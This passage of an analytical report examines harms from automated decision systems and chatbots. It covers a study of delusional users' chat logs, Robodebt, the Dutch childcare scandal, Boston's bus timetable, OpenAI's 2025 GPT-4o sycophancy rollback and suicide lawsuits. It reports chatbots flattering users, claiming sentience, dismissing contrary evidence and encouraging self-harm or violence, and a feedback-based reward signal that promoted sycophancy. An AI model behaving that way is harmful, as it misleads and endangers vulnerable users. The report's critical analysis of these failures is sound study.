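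The researchers defined 28 types of message and used a language model to detect them. It found sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages according to the paper's chart, or more than 80 per cent according to its introduction. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot described the user or the user's ideas as highly significant, for example by saying an idea was worth billions of dollars. In 21.2 per cent, it presented itself as sentient.

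These percentages are probably rough. The researchers checked the labels on 280 randomly chosen messages, each for one type of behaviour. The language model had labelled the behaviour as present in 49 of them, but a majority of the human judges found it in only 25. The researchers' definition of sycophancy is also broad. It includes summarising what the user has just said, as a good listener might, and more than a third of the chatbots' messages did this.

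The researchers checked every message about suicide or violence themselves. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9 per cent. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent of them. The paper gives the rate at which they encouraged it as a third in one place and 17 per cent in another. The lower figure may be a mistake, since it nearly matches the rate of discouragement.

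The chatbots often discouraged suicide, so it is hard to explain these replies by a lack of information about the value of human life. The chatbots failed to act on that information consistently. In other cases the problem was a factual error. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. A system with a better understanding of that user's values could still have made the same error, although one that gave honesty more weight might have admitted doubt sooner.

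Data from these 19 people cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots contribute to delusions, because the researchers recruited users who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much more sycophancy these people received than other users. About four fifths of the chats with a known model were with GPT-4o. Newer models may behave differently, although the smaller number of chats with GPT-5 also contained sycophancy and delusions.

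It is also uncertain whether these people would have become deluded without a chatbot. Some had earlier mental health diagnoses, and people had delusions about machines long before computers. In 1919 a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Jared Moore, the study's lead author, was cautious about cause, saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*).

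The order of events within a conversation can help a little in judging whether a chatbot contributed to a delusion. One participant showed the chatbot articles and comments from acquaintances that contradicted the belief that it was sentient. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the participant that they were in danger for having discovered something that others were trying to suppress. The articles and comments might have ended the delusion, so its response makes it more likely that the chatbot prolonged the delusion, even if it did not start it.

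After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average, but the reason is unclear. Affectionate replies may keep people talking, or people may become affectionate in the conversations they are already most attached to. Moore and colleagues suggest using their findings to recreate the early stages of such conversations with simulated users and test new models on them. These tests could show whether another chatbot would have challenged the person's belief, but not whether the person would have listened.

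## Official inquiries and case reports

Chat logs and hospital files show what a system did, but seldom what its owners knew or why they kept using it. Public inquiries and companies' investigations of their own mistakes can provide some of this information, which helps to establish whether the system misread people's values or the harm came from a policy or commercial interest.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

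From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme became known as Robodebt, and a Royal Commission reported on it in July 2023. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, and found 866,857 discrepancies over three financial years. It then told people to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

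Australian law bases welfare payments on what a person actually earns each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight in a warehouse from July to December, A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year. She claims the benefit only after losing her job. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

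| | Income per fortnight while on benefit | Benefit due per fortnight | Apparent overpayment in 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual income | A$0 | A$500 | A$0 |
| Her averaged income | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$5,850 |

The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435. Averaging would have been correct for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the error fell on people with irregular work. The Commission's expert on averaging wrote on Austaxpolicy that students were especially affected, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

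People had to disprove these debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to the online system.

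The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after becoming caught up in the scheme. It knew of a third death that appeared to result from one of the letters, and was confident there had been others.

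SBS reported that the Commission thought a special compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred an increase in welfare payments. Victims nevertheless reopened their earlier class action using evidence the inquiry had uncovered. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* put total redress at about A$2.4 billion, but most of that is cancelled or refunded debt. The compensation consists of the new A$475 million and A$112 million from the earlier settlement, or about A$1,300 each if divided equally among the 440,000 people affected.

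### An error that officials knew about

There is a good case that Robodebt was not a failure to understand human values. The calculation was a single division, with no machine learning, and it served an unlawful policy whose faults officials had heard about before it began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. That year the Department of Human Services found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff calculated by hand. This was reason enough to stop, although the figure does not show how large the differences were.

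The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The Commission concluded that the head of Human Services knew this would mislead Cabinet and stayed silent, knowing that the government could not make the promised savings without averaging. In 2017 officials withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, until he pressed them. A law firm advised in 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but Social Services left that advice in draft. The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser had reached the same conclusion.

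MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither* still interprets the scheme as a failure of values. It describes average income as a proxy for real income, and argues that the pursuit of efficiency crowded out fairness, compassion and respect. This account fits the mechanism well, because the law's fortnightly test existed so that people would get help when they needed it, and a system that used only the yearly total could not show when that was.

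The article's remedies are less convincing. It suggests that a pilot would have revealed the problem, but the department ran two in 2015, involving 1,000 and 1,600 people. About 60 per cent did not respond when the department tried to contact them, and an official then stopped a written brief on the results from reaching the department's head. The article also recommends putting people back into the process. Yet staff were already using averaging in a manual version of the scheme in 2015, and the unlawful debts continued after 2017, when the department restored a manual step before averaging.

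Automation mattered mainly because it increased the scale. Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, contacting recipients and employers before raising a debt. The online system sent 20,000 notices a week.

The first three links therefore hold. The system did not account for when people earned their money, so it produced false debts, which did serious harm. The fourth holds in the narrow sense that using actual fortnightly income would have prevented the false debts. The department knew how to obtain that information because its staff had done so before. But ministers wanted savings that depended on not obtaining it, so a better understanding of recipients' needs would probably not have changed the policy, though an independent legal check with the power to stop the scheme might have.

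The Commission's recommendations fit this diagnosis. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57, and only two come under automated decision-making. In those two, it asks the government to consider a legal framework that would let experts examine its algorithms, and a body to audit automated decisions. Many of the others concern legal advice, consultation and the duties of public servants.

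### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefit in advance and checked their claims later. During the 2010s it wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments, often of tens of thousands of euros. A rule about repayment explains more of the financial damage than the discriminatory algorithm the authority used, though some accounts blame the algorithm.

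The algorithm was a risk-scoring model introduced in 2013 that estimated how likely an application was to contain errors. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how the model treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk and officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority had concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

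Under the repayment rule, parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of childcare costs could lose the benefit for the entire year. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €9,000, and she could document all but 3 per cent of the costs. She would have had to repay €270 under a proportional rule, but €9,000 under the all-or-nothing rule. If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, the parent also could not get an ordinary repayment plan. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

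The model helps to explain who suffered, and the repayment rule explains most of the size of the debts, though no official figure divides the harm between them. If the model had ignored nationality, the checks would have been spread more fairly, but parents with small gaps in their paperwork would still have faced ruin. Proportional repayments would have prevented a missing receipt from costing a family a year's benefit, but the biased model would still have subjected some groups to more suspicion and more checks. The model also doesn't fully explain who suffered, because many cases began outside it, when a fraud team stopped the benefits of groups of parents who used the same childcare agency.

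Discrimination is also a harm in itself, whatever the size of the debt. The first three links hold well for that harm, since the model was designed to detect errors without giving enough weight to equal treatment. Removing nationality from the model would have partly corrected this, though other information about a family might still have led it to rate foreign parents as riskier. For the financial ruin, the missing value was proportionality, which ministers, officials and courts left out when they applied the rule.

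A parliamentary committee reached a similarly broad conclusion in December 2020. Its report, whose title translates as *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month, and it promised at least €30,000 to each parent recognised as a victim. Tens of thousands have since qualified. The money could clear debts more easily than it could repair marriages and careers that had broken down under the strain.

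### Boston's school timetable

In 2017 Boston's public schools asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help redesign their start times. One bus can serve three schools that start at 7.30, 8.30 and 9.30, but three schools that all start at 8.30 need three buses. Changing one school's start time therefore affects the cost of serving others. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019), by the researchers Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, describes their method. The method uses approximate transport costs to search through possible timetables and compare how well they meet several goals.

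The district wanted teenagers to start school later because early starts deprive them of sleep. It wanted younger children to finish earlier so that fewer would travel home in the dark. It also wanted to spend less on buses and share the convenient times more fairly. These were reasonable goals, and the school committee unanimously approved the reform in December 2017. The district then published a timetable that changed the hours of most schools, with some primary schools starting as early as 7.15.

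Many parents were furious because they had arranged jobs, childcare and other children's journeys around the old times. A school day that ended in the early afternoon could also mean several more hours of paid care. The stated goals concerned age groups, costs and fairness across the city, so a timetable could do well on all of them and still be unworkable for a particular family. For example, a nurse whose shift starts at seven cannot bring her son to school at 7:15. The superintendent withdrew the timetable before the end of the month.

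Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, gave the designers' side in *Wired* in 2018. He argued that the old timetable was also unfair, because whiter and better-off schools tended to have the more convenient times, which the new one would have distributed more evenly. Some of the loudest opposition came from families who stood to lose that advantage. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the old timetable as neutral, but it doesn't address the objection of the nurse, who may be poor and may have had a convenient start time for the first time in years.

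The first two links hold fairly well, because the plan gave too little weight to disruption and parents' working hours, and the early starts followed from the goals it did include. The third does not hold, because no child ever attended school under the timetable. Parents worried for some weeks, and teenagers kept their early starts. The fourth is also uncertain. Counting disruption as a cost would have produced a less disruptive plan, but it would have protected families who already benefited from the old timetable. A designer can easily add disruption to the calculation, but how much of one family's convenience to give up for another child's sleep is a political question. In Boston, the parents who organised fastest had the most influence on the answer.

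### Four days of flattery from GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and completed the release the next day. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

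OpenAI trains its models by combining several reward signals, which measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

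Before release, the update went through several checks that could have caught the problem:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody named sycophancy |

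OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it in a trial, even though testers were uneasy about it. The company later called this the wrong decision. The trial could not have shown whether the testers' unease was justified, because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which can favour flattery.

OpenAI's published rules for the model explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers had discussed the risk for some time, but the training signal and release tests did not adequately cover honesty. The first link therefore holds in the sense that matters for behaviour. The second link is plausible and agrees with the training experiments on user feedback, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the update without the new signal. Restoring the old version stopped the behaviour but also removed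 every other change in the update, so the rollback does not show which change was responsible.

There is little evidence on the third link. OpenAI accepted that sycophantic conversations can cause distress, but it published no estimate of how many of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users the update hurt. The update was also live for only four days. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critical commentary, notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions well before the update, which the author thinks made an existing problem much worse. A user who became deluded that spring might therefore have become deluded with the earlier version too.

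The company promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, to test for sycophancy and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than instant ratings, but it would still miss users who never discover that the chatbot misled them.

### Lawsuits over suicides

Some families claim that chatbots contributed to a relative's suicide. The alleged harm is more serious than anything OpenAI described in its account of the update, but much less certain, because a complaint presents only one side's version of events.

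In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the companion-chatbot company Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the product's design drew him into an intense emotional and sexualised relationship with a chatbot, and that the company failed to protect him when he spoke of suicide. Character.AI argued, among other things, that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and allowed most of the claims to continue. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

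The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged their son's dependence on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. They also claim that OpenAI rushed the model's release and put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he bypassed its safeguards in violation of its terms, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against the company followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. In early 2026 these cases were still pending in the California courts.

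Both sides' descriptions of the Raine conversations could be partly true. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give a dangerous reply at other times, as Moore and colleagues found in the logs they collected. If that happened here, the model was able to respond safely but did not do so consistently. The parents' claim about engagement suggests a different fault, that the company gave their son's safety too little weight in its aims. Internal documents could help distinguish the two, and a trial would be more likely than a settlement to make them public.

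The fourth link is the hardest to establish here. Suicide usually has several causes, and a court would have to consider what the person would have done without the chatbot, or with one that ended the conversation and alerted somebody. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so a verdict for a family would mean the court found it more likely than not that the chatbot contributed to the death. That standard is reasonable for compensation, but it would leave considerable doubt about any single case as scientific evidence. A verdict for the company would leave similar doubt, because a family may be unable to prove a claim that is true.

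### How cases come to light

An inquiry can trace a harm from the early decisions behind it to the people it affected, which no experiment on volunteers can do. The Robodebt commission collected over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Without that evidence, the scheme might still look like an honest arithmetic mistake. But evidence about one scheme doesn't show how many other governments match tax records with benefit claims and get correct results.

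Lawsuits have the same limitation. The world suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025 had died at that rate, there would have been about 45,000 suicides among them in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of those people would have talked to it about their despair. A few dozen transcripts of such conversations could therefore exist whether the chatbot makes suicide more common, makes no difference, or prevents more deaths than it causes. To find out which is true, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use the chatbot, or who used different versions of it.

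Publicity also affects which cases get studied. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy, for instance, responded to a newspaper article about users whose conversations with AI systems had worsened their mental state. Reporters look for severe harm and someone clearly to blame, and lawyers look for a defendant who can pay. These preferences make dramatic failures seem more typical than they are.

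Case reports can also understate harm. Robodebt's victims received a letter naming a sum of money, so they knew something had happened and could compare their experiences. The patients whom the health-cost software ranked too low received no letter, and only researchers with access to the records could find them. A person whose chatbot has gradually made her less willing to apologise has even less reason to complain. Counting scandals will therefore exaggerate some harms and miss others. Better estimates would require auditors to examine systems chosen at random, including those that have never produced a complaint.
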